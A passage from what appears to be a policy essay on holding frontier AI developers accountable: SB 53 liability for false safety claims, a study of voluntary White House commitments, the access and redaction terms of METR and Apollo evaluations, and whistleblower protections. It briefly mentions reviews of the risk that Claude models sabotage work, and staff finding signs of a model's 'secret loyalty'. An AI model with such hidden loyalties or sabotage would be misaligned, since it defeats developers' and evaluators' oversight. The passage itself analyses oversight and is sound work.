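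The tobacco companies lost in court despite the First Amendment, but they had deceived people who were buying cigarettes. A developer that misleads people who never buy its product fits the ordinary idea of fraud less well, although those people may bear most of the risk.

The law should probably protect forecasts but not false statements of fact. If a developer says it tested a model for help with pathogens when it didn't, a court can check that claim, and protecting it adds nothing to scientific debate. A forecast that the risk is 1% should stay protected, unless the company misstates the evidence behind it or privately believes something else. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith comes close to this rule.

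### Promises that nobody enforced

Before these laws, governments relied mostly on companies' promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and 16 companies had signed them by the following summer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what the companies had done to fulfil them.

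The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator required. They ignored leaks and news reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, although it had signed only in July 2024. Companies did worst on the three indicators for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

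A score of zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. The companies had agreed to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard model weights. Some signatories also barely develop models. A high score could overstate what a company did, because it rests on what the company chose to publish about itself. The study is therefore better evidence about what the public could check than about how the companies behaved. Eighteen months after the first companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the signatories had promised.

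Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, tailored to what each company does, with a public report on progress after about six months. SB 53 goes further by making large developers liable for breaking their own frameworks. But those developers still choose most of what they promise, so a company with an undemanding framework can comply easily.

### What evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can check claims that public documents don't support, but their findings reach the public only if their agreements with companies allow it. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, which is why *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* denies that METR "audited" either model.

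Its terms have improved since then.

| METR's work | Could a company block publication? | What could a company redact? | Could METR say that something was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilots | Yes | Everything | No |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, on older terms | Yes | Any part | Only if Anthropic allowed it |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | No, but each company could withdraw silently | Non-public information about itself | Yes |
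| November 2026 work at Anthropic | No | Any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on it |

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues appeared in October 2026, under older terms that the reviewers had accepted before Anthropic announced its new approach. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers had to trust that its veto hadn't influenced what the reviewers were willing to write.

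A favourable review is more believable when the reviewer has the right to say that something is missing. In November, METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss after Anthropic's redactions. But it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October a new approach in which evaluators would see information the company withholds from the public and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's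 own risk assessment teams.

Anthropic can no longer veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides what information belongs in those categories. METR's November documents describe a broader right to redact anything non-public. It would be a significant improvement if a neutral referee, rather than the company, decided disputed redactions.

The rules on redaction also don't cover what a company leaves out. METR (2026) assessed the five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But when METR reviewed the February risk report, it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to omit other non-public evidence. A company that wanted to hide a bad result would therefore be more likely to succeed by omitting it than by redacting it.

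Worried evaluators also can't speak freely. METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on AI companies using non-public information, and warns that even confirming a lack of access to something can reveal information. Companies would be unlikely to share secrets without such rules, but the rules also mean that almost everything evaluators can tell the public has to be in the formal report.

### Four companies in one report

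For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited written reasoning. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though all received a draft a week before publication.

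Any company could withdraw from METR's exercise without the public knowing, as long as it hadn't yet approved the use of its information. If three of ten companies did badly in such an exercise and two of those three withdrew silently, readers would see one poor result among eight companies (12.5%) instead of three among ten (30%). Nothing suggests that any company withdrew from METR's exercise, but readers couldn't have known if one had.

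METR said openly that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It didn't push back on every redaction, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weakly supported claim is often good practice, but these choices all made the report gentler on the companies. METR also said it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

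### Evaluators have to be invited

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify many METR staff under the rules for financial auditors, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR.

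The last point is the most serious. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, so Anthropic's comparison of its arrangement to bank supervision doesn't hold here. The complaint about social ties is weaker as a prediction of what METR would do, since METR later published a less reassuring view of Anthropic's progress than Anthropic's own. But METR could publish that view only because Anthropic had given it access.

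Companies can also refuse to give evaluators access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had worked with the government body before. The news came out in September, the same month Anthropic's chief executive promised evaluators employee-like access.

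OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators get only the access that each assessment needs.

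Under its agreement, Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

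This restriction affects the evidence that would best reveal a gap between a company's private views and its public statements, since an evaluator often learns what staff think by talking to them. But one advantage of requiring a formal confirmation is that, if it concerned catastrophic risk and proved misleading, California could treat it as a statement under SB 53, which it couldn't do with an informal remark.

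Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could then reach their own conclusions, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that reviewers need suitable expertise and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence, though a legal right of access would do more for that independence than any promise from a developer.

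### Staff who report concerns

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees, or silence them by contract, for reporting that they reasonably believe the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

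The law makes retaliation fairly hard to defend. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

But this protection covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found signs of a secret loyalty while fixing something else might not qualify, and neither might a contractor. Other laws protect some of these people. For example, a California rule protects employees who report lawbreaking to the government, though it helps less when the conduct is dangerous but legal.

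SB 53 doesn't protect people who go to the press or the public. Frances Haugen gave Meta's documents to journalists as well as the authorities, and Jacob Coxon published his warning on X. Protecting every public disclosure would be dangerous, since a leaked safety test might teach someone how to build a weapon. But an official who receives a confidential report may do nothing without the public ever finding out.

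Staff who think a company has misled its investors can report it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The reward could make up for a lost career, but it is only available to staff who can present a safety problem as a problem for shareholders.

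### Whether liability makes companies say less

A common objection to all these penalties is that companies can avoid them by saying less. A lawyer who reads "our staff put the risk between 0.1% and 30%" may replace it with "we take safety seriously", which nobody can prove false. Because people are often not suspicious enough when a company withholds information, the public could end up knowing less than before.

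According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR acknowledged in 2025 that disclosure rules could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, and could leak competitive information. METR suggested tiered disclosure, in which a company shares its most sensitive findings only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This addresses the leaks better than the incentive, because a company could still avoid running tests that might reveal risks.

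SB 53 partly answers the objection by requiring developers to publish certain documents, so they cannot legally stay silent altogether. The good-faith exception also helps, because a company that reports the full range of its staff's estimates and explains how it collected them runs little legal risk, whereas one that calls the risk "very low" without qualification has to defend that claim. A sensible lawyer should therefore prefer the more informative statement, though a cautious one may still advise giving no estimate.

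Some evidence suggests that SB 53 hasn't stopped every developer from volunteering information about risk. Anthropic published its August risk report more than seven months after the law took effect, and Mowshowitz thought it revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company didn't have to disclose. Anthropic may not be typical, because it has built its reputation on candour about risk. Nobody knows what it would have published without the law.

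The objection is most persuasive when applied to what companies write internally. If prosecutors can use an employee's email about risks against a company, its managers may tell staff to raise concerns by telephone instead. Investigators would lose the kind of record that exposed the tobacco companies, and safety teams would find it harder to do their work. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring companies to record their risk estimates, and the reasons for them, before each major release. Failing to keep these records would itself be a violation, and any concerns written in them would be evidence that staff had done their job.
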